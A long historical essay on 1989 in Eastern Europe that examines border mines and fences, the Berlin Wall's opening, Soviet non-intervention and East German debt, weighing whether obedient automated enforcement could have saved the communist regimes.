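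The Chinese method would have been harder to copy in a small country. A soldier from a distant province could seem like an outsider in Beijing, but East German or Czechoslovak conscripts spoke the same language as the crowds and came from towns that had their own protests. The workers from Oltenia show how quickly a government could lose control of men it brought in from elsewhere.

Still, China makes it harder to argue that reluctant soldiers alone decided the outcome in East Germany. Deng and Honecker both failed in their first attempts against very large crowds. Deng then assembled a bigger army and allowed it to shoot, while Honecker banned firearms.

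## What did automatic weapons and alarms do on the communist borders?

No government in 1989 had machines that could replace soldiers in a city square, but two communist states had used automatic devices on their borders. East Germany used a crude automatic weapon against its own citizens for more than a decade and had removed the devices by the end of 1984. Hungary had an electric fence that raised an alarm when touched, and began dismantling it in May 1989. Both decisions are evidence of how communist leaders treated enforcement devices that could not disobey them.

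### The SM-70

The East German weapon was the SM-70, a fragmentation mine that border troops mounted on the fence facing West Germany. The Stasi Mediathek's *Anschauungsskizzen zu Aufbau und Funktionsweise der Splittermine SM-70* ("Sketches of the Construction and Operation of the SM-70 Fragmentation Mine"), a set of drawings from 1974, shows how it worked. A funnel-shaped body held an explosive charge and metal splinters, and a steel tube beneath it contained a switch connected to taut wires. Pulling a wire closed the firing circuit, and so did cutting it, because the switch also reacted to a loss of tension. The fragments scattered on the East German side of the fence and could kill at up to 25 metres.

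From late 1970, East Germany installed about 60,000 of these devices along roughly 440 kilometres of the 1,381-kilometre border, mostly in rural areas where escapes were likely. It installed none on the Berlin Wall. The devices cost about 100,000 East German marks per kilometre.

The SM-70 was a mine, but East Germany's public name for it, "automatic firing device", led many people in the West to imagine a gun that found its own targets. Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner living in Hamburg, corrected this impression in 1976 when he took two of the devices off the fence and brought them to the West. When he returned for a third, a squad lying in ambush shot him dead. Someone who knew how could dismantle the mines, so the government had to post armed men to guard them.

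The SM-70 resembled automated enforcement only in that it fired without a human present who could refuse. It could not distinguish a refugee from a border guard or a deer, and birds, snow and falling branches also set it off. It could not warn or arrest anyone. A commander could not aim it at a particular person, move it to Leipzig or make it hold fire for an evening. The government decided once, when it installed the device, and could reverse that decision only by disconnecting or removing the device. These limits were acceptable on a closed strip of countryside where the authorities treated any stranger as a fugitive, but they would have made the device useless for clearing a street.

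### Deaths and escapes

Hertle and Sälter, in *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* ("The Dead of the Wall and the Border"), give figures from the Berlin prosecutors, who counted only deaths they could attribute to an act of violence. Mines killed 33 people, a total that does not separate SM-70s from buried mines. Outside Berlin, border forces killed another 50 people by gunfire or other violence after the Wall went up in August 1961. Mines also injured 253 people, including 101 border soldiers. A Freie Universität Berlin list of incidents includes two soldiers hurt in March and April 1974 while searching for or marking mines.

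The devices stopped most of the people who reached them, but few people got that far. The East German army counted 4,956 attempts to cross the border between January 1974 and November 1979. Police caught 3,984 of these people in the restricted zone, a strip about five kilometres deep that nobody could enter without a permit. The SM-70s killed or injured 43, and 12 got past them. Police and local residents who watched for strangers therefore prevented most escapes. Hertle and Sälter cite a military rule that barriers are fully effective only when guards cover them with gunfire.

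These figures leave out everyone who stayed at home because of the mines. Nobody can count those people, but annual totals of successful escapes give some indication. German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)* shows that 901 people got through the fortifications in 1970, 1,842 in 1973 and 283 in 1982. The totals appear to include Berlin, and they had been falling since 1961, so the SM-70 can account for only part of the decline. Border troops were also building better fences and more watchtowers in the same years.

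Escapes fell at first when East Germany removed the devices, from 228 in 1983 to 192 in 1984 and 160 in 1985, the first full year without SM-70s. They then rose to 590 in 1988. Legal emigration may have caused the early fall. East Germany let almost 35,000 people emigrate in 1984, more than four times as many as the year before, and some of them might otherwise have tried to cross the fence.

### Why Honecker removed them

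Honecker announced on 5 October 1983 that East Germany would dismantle the devices. According to Chronik der Mauer, a website on the history of the Berlin Wall, the last of them had been removed by 31 December 1984 and the buried landmines by 1 July 1985. As a legal reason for the decision, the website cites a United Nations convention on inhumane weapons that took effect for East Germany on 2 December 1983. One of the convention's protocols prohibited the use of mines and booby traps against civilians.

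The other explanation is that East Germany removed the weapons in return for West German credit. In 1983 and 1984 West German banks lent it about two billion Deutschmarks, with a guarantee from their government. Franz Josef Strauß, the conservative premier of Bavaria, arranged the loans in secret talks with Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski, the East German official in charge of raising hard currency. According to Strauß's later account, Schalck brought him a confidential letter from Honecker on 25 May 1983 that listed what East Germany would do in return for credit, including removing the automatic weapons starting that autumn.

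The first loan followed in July. Later that month, according to the East German minutes, Strauß told Honecker that abolishing the automatic devices and the order to shoot at the border would bring an enormous change of mood in West Germany. East Germany was already looking for a second loan when Schalck told Strauß in late September that the devices would be removed. Honecker announced this publicly about a week later.

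Chancellor Helmut Kohl had wanted a binding exchange of money for concessions, but East Germany refused. Honecker wanted to be able to tell Moscow that the deal did not impair East German sovereignty. Kieninger, in *Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski*, calls the link between the two obvious but finds no contract that required the concessions. Kieninger mentions assurances and informal notes, but Bonn seems to have failed to get even an unsigned list of concessions for the first loan, partly because Strauß opposed it.

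At a panel discussion in Berlin, the historian Peter Fäßler listed the removal of the devices among the concessions West Germany received for the loans, according to Bundesstiftung Aufarbeitung's *Milliarden D-Mark für die DDR* (2013) ("Billions of Deutschmarks for East Germany"). Rüdiger Kass, a retired West German official, said at the same event that Bonn knew it could achieve nothing by pressure and had to struggle for small improvements. Vera Lengsfeld, a former East German civil rights activist, thought Bonn could have demanded more.

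Removal was therefore not a formal condition of either loan, but East Germany privately offered it as part of the exchange. The timing suggests that the convention mattered less than the loans. Honecker made his offer in May, more than six months before the convention took effect, and his troops then took another year after it did to remove the last SM-70. A government mainly concerned with the convention would have moved faster. But the convention gave Honecker a respectable public reason for a step that might otherwise have looked like a concession made for money. Kieninger writes that Soviet leaders accused him in 1984 of selling out socialism for economic help.

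By then, Honecker reportedly thought the devices were expensive, troublesome and bad for the country's image, and planned to replace them with an electronic border system that East Germany ultimately could not afford. If so, he was offering West Germany something he already wanted to get rid of, which would help explain why he agreed so readily.

After the mines were removed, the border depended on guards with rifles. *Victims of the Wall* explains that no law required guards to shoot to kill, but bonuses, commendations and political training turned the permission to shoot into a kind of obligation. In February 1989 guards at the Berlin Wall shot dead Chris Gueffroy, a young man trying to escape. On 3 April, following a statement by Honecker, commanders told the guards to stop using firearms to prevent crossings. The leadership had now given up both automatic weapons and shooting by guards,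 but not because the guards had refused to shoot.

### Hungary's signal fence

Hungary's fence on the Austrian border was a double line of wire with an electronic system that alerted guards when somebody touched it. The fence did not injure anyone, so soldiers had to go and catch the person. Sallai, in *Vasfüggöny a magyar államhatár mentén* ("The Iron Curtain along the Hungarian Border"), writes that it was a Soviet invention and replaced a minefield. *Hungary to Dismantle Border 'Iron Curtain'*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, dates its installation to 1967.

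By the late 1980s the wire in Hungary's border fence was rusting, and animals caused many false alarms. Renewing the system would have meant buying wire abroad for hard currency. In 1988 Hungary introduced a passport that let its citizens travel freely, which Sallai says greatly reduced the fence's importance. The fence now mainly stopped citizens of allied countries, so Hungary was paying to enforce travel bans such as East Germany's.

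Prime Minister Németh later said that he had removed the money for maintaining Hungary's border fence from the budget. The party leadership agreed in late February 1989 to remove the fence, and border guards began cutting it down on 2 May in front of Western television crews. Colonel Balazs Novaki of the border guard told reporters that political conditions were right for removing it and that a democratising Hungary did not need it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hungary Tears Down Section of ‘Iron Curtain’*. The work was to cover about 160 miles of fence and cost up to $800,000.

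After Hungary removed the alarm, its guards still turned back East Germans who tried to cross the border without permission. On 19 August, more than 900 East Germans rushed through a border gate during a picnic that Austrians and Hungarians were holding there, and the guards did not shoot. Machines programmed to hold the gate could have stopped them. But thousands more East Germans were waiting in Hungary, and the government would still have had to decide what to do with them.

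Hungary's foreign minister, Gyula Horn, travelled to East Berlin to ask for an agreement between the two German states. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), East German officials wanted Hungary to persuade the refugees to go home, and Horn hinted that his government would otherwise find its own solution. The East German Politburo discussed the problem on 5 September. East Germany's foreign minister, Oskar Fischer, had asked for a meeting of Warsaw Pact foreign ministers, but his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, had turned him down. Minutes published by the Center for History and New Media show that some of those present considered Hungary's actions a betrayal of socialism. Mielke, the head of the Stasi, still thought arguments might win the Hungarians over.

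On the evening of 10 September Horn announced that East Germans could leave for Austria, and they began crossing at midnight. Many drove through ordinary checkpoints with the guards' permission, so even a new and perfectly reliable fence would not have stopped them. SM-70s on East Germany's own western border would not have stopped them either. In 1988 more than 9,000 East Germans had escaped through other countries or by similar routes, compared with the 590 who got through the fortifications. The SED would have had to stop its citizens from travelling to Hungary, or control machines on Hungarian soil, to close the Hungarian route.

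East Germany gave up the SM-70 for credit and a better reputation, and Hungary gave up its fence because it was expensive and no longer suited government policy. Neither system ended because an enforcer refused to act. Automated enforcement removes the risk of refusal, but it protects a regime only as long as the government wants to keep it running and can pay for it. This evidence is limited because both systems were directed against individuals trying to leave, and neither government was facing a crowd when it decided to remove them. Leaders with demonstrators outside party headquarters might have refused to give up their machines, however much money was at stake.

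### The Berlin Wall on 9 November

By early November tens of thousands of East Germans were leaving through Czechoslovakia, and Krenz's government drafted a new travel rule. It would let citizens apply for visas for private trips or permanent departure without giving special reasons, and leave directly for West Germany or West Berlin. The government planned to publish the rule on the morning of 10 November, which would have given the border guards time to receive instructions.

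Krenz handed the text to Günter Schabowski, the SED's secretary in Berlin, who was about to hold a televised press conference. Schabowski had missed the discussion of the rule and did not know about the planned delay. He read the text out shortly before seven in the evening. When a reporter asked when the rule would take effect, he looked through his papers and replied that, as far as he knew, it took effect immediately. Western news programmes reported that East Germany was opening its border, and people in East Berlin went to see for themselves.

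The guards had no instructions about a new rule. Harald Jäger, the Stasi lieutenant colonel in charge of passport control at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing, telephoned his superiors repeatedly, but they did not allow him to open the gate. Later they told him to let the most insistent people through and to stamp their identity papers so that they could not return. This was meant to calm the crowd but encouraged everyone else to push forward. At about half past eleven, with thousands pressing against the barrier, Jäger opened it on his own authority. Other crossings in the city opened around midnight.

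Nobody had ordered Jäger to use force, so this was not enforcer refusal in the strict sense. He broke the rule that people needed a visa to cross, after his superiors had failed to tell him how to enforce it against such a crowd. A machine in his place would have kept letting through people with visas and turning back the rest, as last instructed. Under the order of April 1989, it would not have fired on the crowd. If the barrier was strong enough, it would have stayed shut all night, and people at the front would have been in growing danger of being crushed.

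The delay would probably have lasted until the next morning, when the new rule was due to take effect and police offices could begin issuing visas. An orderly start might have helped the SED, because people would have queued for visas instead of walking past the guards, and Krenz could have claimed credit for the reform. But the government had already decided to let almost anyone travel, so the Wall would have lost its purpose within days either way.

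Machines last updated before April might have fired on people who believed, after listening to a member of the Politburo, that they were free to cross. The leadership had not ordered such a massacre and would have struggled to explain it. Jäger, by contrast, could see that his instructions no longer fitted the situation.

Krenz could also have used the extra hours to disown Schabowski's statement and keep the border closed. With machines at every crossing, he would not have had to worry about whether the guards would obey. But East Germans could still have left through Czechoslovakia without going near the Wall, which was the problem that had led his government to write the new rule.

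## Could the East European regimes have used force against Moscow's wishes?

In the autumn of 1989, an East European government that wanted to put down its own population could no longer count on Soviet soldiers. It still had its own police, army and militia, and in the hypothetical case it would also have had machines. The machines might have replaced the troops that Moscow was no longer willing to send. But if the government needed Soviet permission to use force, and Moscow objected to any crackdown, it could not have used either machines or policemen.

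### What the Soviet guarantee consisted of

In *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*, Kramer (2025) describes the Warsaw Pact's main purpose as policing its own members, ahead of defence against the West. In 1956 Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia were willing to send troops to Hungary, but the Soviet army acted alone. In 1968 Brezhnev wanted the invasion of Czechoslovakia to look like a joint effort, so troops from Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria took part. East Germany sent only a liaison unit, because Poland's leader and Czechoslovak hardliners had warned Brezhnev that German combat troops would cause a political backlash.

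The alliance also gave Moscow power over the governments it protected. Soviet officers dominated the command, and a secret statute of March 1980 would have put the allied armies under direct Soviet control in wartime. Only Romania rejected it. The other armies trained for an offensive against NATO and spent little time on defences that could have hindered a Soviet invasion, so their leaders had no army prepared to resist Moscow if they defied it. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, also had extensive influence over East Germany's Stasi, as Kramer notes in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc*.

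Moscow supplied its allies with oil and gas well below world prices and took generally low-quality manufactured goods in return. The historian Savranskaya adds in *The Logic of 1989* that it paid them substantial subsidies when it feared unrest, most recently in Poland in 1980 and 1981. In January 1987 Gorbachev raised with his Politburo the idea of using the oil and gas "spigot" as an instrument of foreign policy. By March 1988 he was more concerned about the cost. His prime minister told the Politburo that month that the world price of oil had fallen from 180 to 54 roubles a ton, and Gorbachev said that the Soviet population had to come first in dealings with the allies.

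The guarantee usually worked without Soviet troops having to intervene. Kramer argues that after 1956, one of the main deterrents to an uprising was the knowledge that they would come if necessary. People still feared intervention after Moscow had abandoned the policy. During the Polish and Hungarian negotiations of 1989, opposition leaders repeatedly promised loyalty to the Warsaw Pact so as not to provoke Moscow.

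### When did it end?

Savranskaya dates the change in Soviet policy to Gorbachev's first months in office. In March 1985, after his predecessor's funeral, he met the allied leaders in Moscow. His foreign policy adviser Anatoly Chernyaev later recalled that Gorbachev had told them the Brezhnev Doctrine was finished and that he would not interfere even if they asked him to. Savranskaya accepts this account, but she did not have the transcript of the meeting, only Gorbachev's report to party secretaries.

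The transcript became available in December 2010 after repeated requests from Kramer, who says it contradicts Gorbachev's memory of the meeting. Chernyaev became an adviser only in 1986, so Kramer doubts that he could have known what Gorbachev told the allies a year earlier. Kramer finds no record from 1985 to 1988 of Gorbachev telling an allied government, or even hinting, that the Soviet Union would stop defending communist rule.

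Savranskaya and Kramer rely partly on the same texts. In May 1986 Gorbachev told Soviet diplomats that the allies were not small children whom Moscow had to lead to kindergarten. Savranskaya quotes him as willing to trust their search for national approaches. Kramer quotes his remark that any allied initiative without Soviet support would fail from the start. A month later Gorbachev sent the Politburo a long memorandum on the bloc. Savranskaya stresses that he called for leading by example, while Kramer stresses that he promised the Soviet Union would remain the guarantor of its allies' "socialist gains", a phrase at the core of the Brezhnev Doctrine.

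Gorbachev said all of these things, so the dispute is partly about which to take seriously. Allied leaders had to judge by what he told them, and on this Kramer's evidence is stronger, though Savranskaya may well be right that his attitude began to change in 1985. On a visit to Bratislava in April 1987, Gorbachev publicly defended the conclusions that Moscow and Prague had drawn in 1968. A Czechoslovak official who heard him had no reason to think that the guarantee had lapsed. Savranskaya herself says that Gorbachev long kept the limits of Soviet tolerance ambiguous.

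His public position changed in 1988. In June he condemned imposing a social system from outside, especially by military means. In December he announced that the Soviet Union would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,300 tanks from Eastern Europe within two years, without waiting for NATO to do the same. Honecker, whose country would lose the most Soviet troops, learned of the plan three days before the announcement.

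Soviet leaders secretly decided in March 1989 not to intervene. In January Vadim Zagladin, an aide to Gorbachev, had warned him that old promises of military help might force the Soviet Union into actions that would destroy what its new foreign policy had achieved. Gorbachev ordered a review. On 25 March the foreign minister, the defence minister and a third senior official reported that Soviet treaty obligations covered only attacks from abroad. The treaties with East Germany and Czechoslovakia also mentioned the defence of socialist gains, which Soviet leaders had always taken to include defence against internal threats, but the three officials declared that reading invalid.

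They advised against rewriting the treaties, because that could unsettle the allied governments. Zagladin had suggested telling the Americans in confidence, but the three rejected this because they thought the news would leak and the allies would suspect a conspiracy. The Politburo adopted the new policy later that month and did not inform the East European leaders, for fear of demoralising them. According to Kramer, Gorbachev wanted his colleagues to share responsibility in advance, so that they could not turn on him later for letting an ally fall.

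### Lévesque's enigma

Savranskaya concludes that Soviet leaders never seriously considered using force to hold the alliance together. Gorbachev hoped to bring his country into a "common European home", cut military spending and reform the economy, and in her view an invasion would have ruined all of this. The Soviet Union had treated Eastern Europe as a security belt for more than forty years, and the political scientist Jacques Lévesque called its peaceful response "the enigma of 1989". Savranskaya sees no enigma, given Gorbachev's aims, and points out that Lévesque also thought force highly unlikely by 1989.

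Kramer agrees that Gorbachev was determined to avoid intervention, but disputes that circumstances left the Soviet Union no alternative. He thinks any of the three older Politburo members who might have become leader in 1985 would have enforced the Brezhnev Doctrine.

Gorbachev's care to bind the Politburo beforehand in early 1989 supports Kramer here, since it would have been unnecessary if nobody in Moscow could have imagined another invasion. One of his advisers, Georgy Shakhnazarov, had written in October 1988 that Moscow must rule out putting down crises by military means. In the same memorandum, he warned that if one or more allies reached a crisis point, the Soviet Union would have to rescue them, with enormous losses, including lives. He used this warning to argue for early reform, but it shows that the old obligation still seemed real to him.

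### What the allied leaders knew

Savranskaya thinks that by the summer of 1989 the allied leaders must have known that Soviet troops would not protect them from their own populations. As early as February, Gyula Horn of Hungary told his party's Central Committee that intervention within the Warsaw Pact was out of the question. In July Gorbachev told the Council of Europe in Strasbourg that any interference in another country's affairs was impermissible, even between allies.

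Horn belonged to a reformist government with good connections in Moscow. The hardliners had less reason to believe the news and received mixed signals. In August Ceaușescu, who had denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, secretly asked the other Warsaw Pact states to help stop Solidarity from forming a government in Poland. The Soviet Politburo told him to drop the idea. But in September Yegor Ligachev, a Soviet Politburo member who disliked Gorbachev's reforms, visited East Berlin and assured Honecker of full Soviet support. According to Kramer, Honecker had begun to worry that Moscow would abandon him but still hoped that it would never let the SED lose power.

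Knowing that the guarantee had gone would not have helped a government use force, but it could have given the government a reason to pretend that the guarantee still held. Savranskaya asks why the allied leaders did not act as if Soviet troops might still come, as the Polish authorities had done in 1981, when Moscow was reluctant to invade. The opposition's caution suggests that this bluff could have worked for a time. It would have become harder after each Soviet speech, and almost impossible after August 1989, when Moscow accepted a Polish government led by Solidarity.

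### Beijing seen from Moscow and East Berlin

Gorbachev was in Beijing from 15 to 18 May 1989, while students occupied Tiananmen Square. Crowds welcomed him with his portrait and called him a messenger of democracy. When a journalist asked what he would do about such protests in Moscow, he said he would look for political methods.

Three of Gorbachev's advisers later told Kramer that the massacre in China shocked him. Alexander Yakovlev, his closest ally in the Politburo, recalled that he and Gorbachev realised at once that they had to avoid doing what China had done. The advisers gave these accounts nine to fourteen years later, and Gorbachev was more guarded at the time. When the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov began to denounce the killings in the Soviet parliament, Gorbachev switched off the microphone. By early August he had told the parliament that he deplored the tragedy and favoured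 dialogue, but also that each people solved its problems in its own way.

Gorbachev had recently dealt with the aftermath of a crackdown at home. In April, Soviet troops killed 19 people while breaking up a demonstration in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia. According to Kramer, they acted without Gorbachev's authorisation and against his wishes. Weeks of recrimination followed. A crackdown in Eastern Europe on the scale of China's would have killed many times as many people, near Soviet garrisons and in view of the Western governments whose trust he wanted.

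Kramer counts East Germany's leaders among the keenest supporters of a "Chinese solution" to unrest, like the crackdown in Beijing. But he argues that they knew they could not copy Deng without at least tacit Soviet approval, and probably direct support. Hungary's government, by contrast, condemned the Beijing killings and tacitly allowed thousands of people to protest outside the Chinese embassy in Budapest. By the summer, the bloc's governments disagreed on whether a communist government could still shoot demonstrators.

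### Did a local crackdown need Soviet permission?

According to Kramer, East Germany's leaders planned to use only their own forces, but concluded that an operation on the Chinese scale would be impractical if Moscow strongly objected, because of the size of the Soviet garrison and the KGB's hold over the Stasi. He writes that Honecker and Mielke hoped until the last moment that Gorbachev would approve a full-scale crackdown. Soviet officials instead told the SED through every available channel that they wanted change without repression, and the 380,000 Soviet troops in the country received orders to stay in their barracks.

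The evidence for this is thinner than for the secret decision of March. The account of the order to the garrison comes from the memoirs of Vyacheslav Kochemasov, the Soviet ambassador in East Berlin. Kramer bases the judgement that a crackdown would be impractical on interviews Honecker gave after his fall. Honecker had an obvious interest in saying that Moscow had constrained him, since this shifted the blame for his defeat.

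The order to stay in barracks meant that Soviet soldiers would neither rescue the SED nor step between East German policemen and a crowd, so it did not ban local repression. Kramer's claim about permission therefore rests on the diplomatic messages and on what the SED believed would happen if it ignored them.

Events in early October suggest that Soviet disapproval had limited effect. The beatings in East Berlin took place during Gorbachev's visit, and nobody seems to have thought that batons and arrests required Soviet consent. Savranskaya writes that the East German leadership decided against the Chinese method because it knew that Soviet troops would not help. This explains the absence of any order to shoot better than it explains the retreat in Leipzig, which local commanders and one minister arranged within minutes when they saw the size of the crowd.

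Martin Sabrow, who edited the volume on force in 1989, doubts that the loss of the Soviet guarantee explains East German restraint. The SED had enough forces to attack a march without Soviet tanks. His doubt is justified if the guarantee only supplied extra troops, but it also protected the regime if an attack failed. A commander who attacked so large a crowd might lose, and in earlier decades Soviet troops would have intervened. In October 1989 a failed attack could have ended the regime that evening, so even a government with enough men had a new reason not to risk them.

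Poland offers clearer evidence that Moscow's attitude could stop a plan. Before the June 1989 election, the Polish interior ministry had prepared for martial law in case the result was unacceptable. After the communists lost, Gorbachev accepted the result and the ministry shelved the plans. In August the party's new leader, Mieczysław Rakowski, demanded more posts in the Solidarity-led government. Gorbachev spoke to him by telephone for forty minutes and advised against a confrontation, and Rakowski gave way immediately. But the Polish party was already divided and negotiating, so Moscow needed to apply less pressure there than in East Berlin.

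Gorbachev could also work through a leader's rivals. On 7 October he warned the SED Politburo that parties which fell behind would suffer for it, and he spoke separately with Krenz about replacing Honecker, according to Kramer. Four days later the Soviet ambassador reported that Krenz was about to act. In Bulgaria, Mladenov also got Moscow's approval before he moved against Zhivkov. A rival who wanted Soviet support had good reason to avoid bloodshed, and a leader who ordered a massacre would have given his rivals an excuse to remove him.

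Krenz went to Moscow as party leader on 1 November, too late for the visit to explain the restraint in Leipzig. Whatever Gorbachev told him could only have confirmed a policy the SED had already adopted.

### Could machines have replaced the guarantee?

Machines that always obeyed could have done much of what a Soviet rescue force would have done, and they would have been available at once, without a request to Moscow. With them in reserve, a government could have survived a failed attack on one march. If Honecker's colleagues held back mainly because they had nothing to fall back on, having such machines could have changed their decision.

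Whether the regimes could have ignored a Soviet objection depends on how Moscow could have punished them. The Soviet garrison was easily large enough to disarm a few thousand machines. But Gorbachev had decided to keep Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe's internal conflicts, and sending them against a communist government to defend demonstrators would have been even more extraordinary than invading to save such a government. Moscow could more easily have stopped machines it had supplied, but the machines in this scenario cannot be switched off from abroad.

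Cutting off oil and gas would have been a more credible threat. East Germany had no money to replace Soviet supplies at world prices, so a serious reduction would have damaged its economy within months. But it would also have hurt the population and risked the violent upheaval Gorbachev most wanted to prevent, so he might have hesitated to carry it out. Neither measure would have saved the marchers on the night of an attack.

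Replacing the leader would have been quicker and easier. Whoever led the party would have controlled the machines, so a Politburo majority that removed Honecker would have taken control of them. If Honecker had used the machines to kill hundreds of people against Soviet advice, Krenz would have had a stronger case against him and more encouragement from Moscow. But Krenz would have inherited quiet streets and machines that could keep them quiet, and he might not have given up either.

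Gorbachev might also have accepted a crackdown that succeeded quickly. He did not break with China after Tiananmen, and in Moscow men like Ligachev would have defended the SED. Kramer calls the situation Gorbachev feared the "Khrushchev Dilemma", after Khrushchev's position during the Hungarian revolution of 1956. If a violent revolt broke out in an important allied country, Gorbachev would have to send troops and lose his reforms, or stand aside and risk removal by his own hardliners. A government that restored order with automated enforcement would have spared him that choice. It would also have embarrassed him far more than Deng had, because the dead would have been citizens of a state that depended on Soviet troops and oil.

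Soviet consent was therefore probably not strictly necessary for clearing the streets in October 1989, but without it an order to shoot was much less likely. Soviet consent mattered more for survival to 1995, because a regime that had defied Moscow would have depended for years on fuel from the Soviet Union, which already considered its allies too expensive.

### Romania and Bulgaria

Soviet troops had left Romania in 1958, and from the mid-1960s the country took only a limited part in the Warsaw Pact. Ceaușescu had no Soviet garrison to stop him and could not expect a Soviet rescue. Kramer suggests that the violence of December 1989 might not have occurred if Moscow had had as much influence in Bucharest as it did elsewhere in the bloc. His argument fits the pattern of 1989, in which the leader furthest from Soviet control was the one who sent soldiers to shoot at crowds in the main cities.

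Bulgaria had no Soviet garrison either, but its leaders were much closer to Moscow than Ceaușescu was. Bulgarian forces still killed ethnic Turkish demonstrators in May 1989, two months after the secret Soviet decision, and Moscow did not prevent it. Few people died and the protests were far from the capital, so the killings attracted less attention than a massacre in Sofia would have. Moscow apparently tolerated some shooting, at least where it did not threaten Gorbachev's relations with the West.

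The fighting in Romania also tested how firm the Soviet decision not to intervene was. Someone fired at the Soviet embassy in Bucharest, and according to Kramer the Securitate threatened to blow up nuclear power stations near the Soviet border. The American government said publicly that it would accept Soviet intervention on the side of the revolution. When the Soviet Politburo discussed the crisis on 23 December, Gorbachev did not seriously raise the possibility of intervening. If he would not send troops to Romania with American approval, he was unlikely to have sent them against an East German government that had just cleared protesters from its streets.

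## How close were the regimes to bankruptcy, and could force have bought time?

By 1989 Moscow no longer wanted to spend more on its allies, and several of them relied on Western loans to keep their shops and factories supplied. Automated enforcement could have replaced Soviet soldiers, but not earned hard currency. A government that cleared its streets by force might have lost access to those loans. How much that mattered depends on how long a state can govern without paying its debts.

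### How the debt grew

In the 1970s East European governments borrowed from the West to buy modern machinery and consumer goods. They expected to repay the loans by selling the new factories' products to the West. This plan failed in East Germany, for example. After Honecker became party leader there in 1971, he promised new housing, higher wages and pensions, and better-stocked shops. Hertle, in *The Fall of the Wall*, describes these promises as compensation for the regime's lack of legitimacy. The Czechoslovak reforms of 1968 and the unrest among Polish workers in 1970 had frightened the leadership.

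East Germany's exports never caught up with its spending. Schürer, Beil and colleagues calculated in *Analyse der ökonomischen Lage der DDR mit Schlußfolgerungen* ("Analysis of the Economic Situation of the GDR, with Conclusions", 1989) that between 1971 and 1980 the country imported 21 billion Valutamark (an accounting unit worth roughly one West German mark) more from the West than it exported there. Its labour productivity was 40 percent below West Germany's, and its microelectronic components cost several times the world price to make.

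According to Hertle's *Die DDR an die Sowjetunion verkaufen* ("Selling East Germany to the Soviet Union", 2009), East Germany was in a debt trap from 1978 and could pay interest and maturing loans only by taking out new ones. In 1979 officials proposed large price increases, which would have reduced consumption. The Politburo dropped the idea after the Stasi warned that the increases could set off "counter-revolutionary" riots. The leaders thus kept borrowing partly because they feared their own population. Automated enforcement might have made them more willing to raise prices in 1979, but if it had arrived in 1989 it would have been too late to prevent the debt.

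Western interest rates rose sharply after 1979, which made the debt trap worse. Over the three years from 1986 to 1988, East Germany exported about 1 billion Valutamark more to the West than it imported, but interest and other borrowing costs came to about 13 billion. It borrowed most of the missing 12 billion.

A debtor in this position depends on new loans, so its lenders can ask for more than interest. In early 1982 East and West German negotiators discussed a joint finance company in Zurich that would lend East Germany 4 to 5 billion Deutschmarks. In return, according to Stasi-Mediathek, East Germany would have lowered the age at which its citizens could travel to the West. Hertle thinks the plan failed partly because a written commitment of this kind would have humiliated the SED in front of Moscow.

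### The West German rescue

Lending to the bloc almost stopped in 1982, after Poland and Romania had trouble paying their debts and the Polish government imposed martial law. Western banks stopped lending to East Germany as well, and the Soviet Union did not replace the lost credit. In August 1981 Brezhnev had told Honecker to expect no Soviet trade credits for four years. He then cut deliveries of oil, the most important raw material for East Germany's exports to the West.

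The SED responded by selling whatever the West would buy, including butter, meat, eggs, cement, bicycles and weapons, often at a loss and mostly by diverting goods from its own shops. Its plan for 1983 required an export surplus of 9.3 billion Valutamark, more than twice the surplus of 1982. The Stasi's economic department considered some of the targets unrealistic, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Sicherheitspolitischer Standpunkt zum Ansatz für den Volkswirtschaftsplan 1983* (1982).

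In January 1982 the same department had concluded in a secret paper that East Germany could no longer solve its economic problems by itself. The department proposed asking the Soviet Union to take over most of the Western debt. In exchange, East Germany would largely break off trade with the West. Moscow was unlikely to agree after Brezhnev's message to Honecker, but the paper shows that some people in the security apparatus preferred isolation to dependence on Bonn.

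Two West German loans, 1 billion Deutschmarks in 1983 and 950 million in 1984, accompanied the removal of the border weapons and ended the emergency. The West German government secured its guarantee of the loans against its own future payments to East Germany for the use of the transit routes to West Berlin. It also paid about another billion with much less publicity, of which 300 million was for postal services and 700 million was for the release of 4,905 political prisoners and the emigration of more than 45,000 other people.

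East Germany deposited most of these 3 billion marks in Western banks instead of spending them. Other lenders could see that it had money and began to lend again. Hertle concludes that Bonn's help played a decisive part in postponing the economic collapse that SED officials feared. West Germany had shown that it could rescue the SED, so the SED had a strong reason to avoid anything that would rule out a second rescue.

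### Schürer's report

In April 1988 Gerhard Schürer, the head of the State Planning Commission, wrote to Honecker to ask for a fundamental change in economic policy, but Günter Mittag, the party's economics secretary, rejected his proposals, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Zur Prüfung des Materials des SPK-Vorsitzenden Gerhard Schürer zum Volkswirtschaftsplan 1989* (1988). On 16 May 1989 Schürer told a small group of leaders that the Western debt was growing by 500 million Valutamark a month and that the country would be insolvent by 1991. The Politburo still did not dare to lower living standards in the months before East Germany's fortieth anniversary.

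After Honecker's fall, Krenz asked for an honest account of the economy. Schürer and four colleagues, including Schalck, delivered it on 30 October. They put East Germany's debt to the West at 49 billion Valutamark, up from 2 billion in 1970 and about four times what the country would earn from exports to the West in 1989. Planned hard-currency income would cover only 35 percent of hard-currency spending that year, with the rest to come from bank loans and other sources. Interest and repayments came to 150 percent of exports, while an international rule of thumb set the limit at 25 percent.

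Schürer and colleagues estimated that stopping the debt from growing in 1990 would require cutting consumption by 25 to 30 percent, which they said would make East Germany "ungovernable". They also worked out a slower course in which the export surplus would rise every year, from 2 billion Valutamark in 1990 to 11.3 billion in 1995. Even then, the debt would have peaked at 63 billion in 1992 and fallen only to 57 billion by the end of 1995. They saw no realistic way of achieving such surpluses.

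"Ungovernable" is a prediction about how crowds would behave, so automated enforcement bears directly on it. A government that had it might have risked a cut in living standards that it would not have risked with police alone. But Schürer and his colleagues added that, even if the population accepted the sacrifice, the economy could not produce enough goods that foreigners would buy, a problem that automated enforcement would not have solved.

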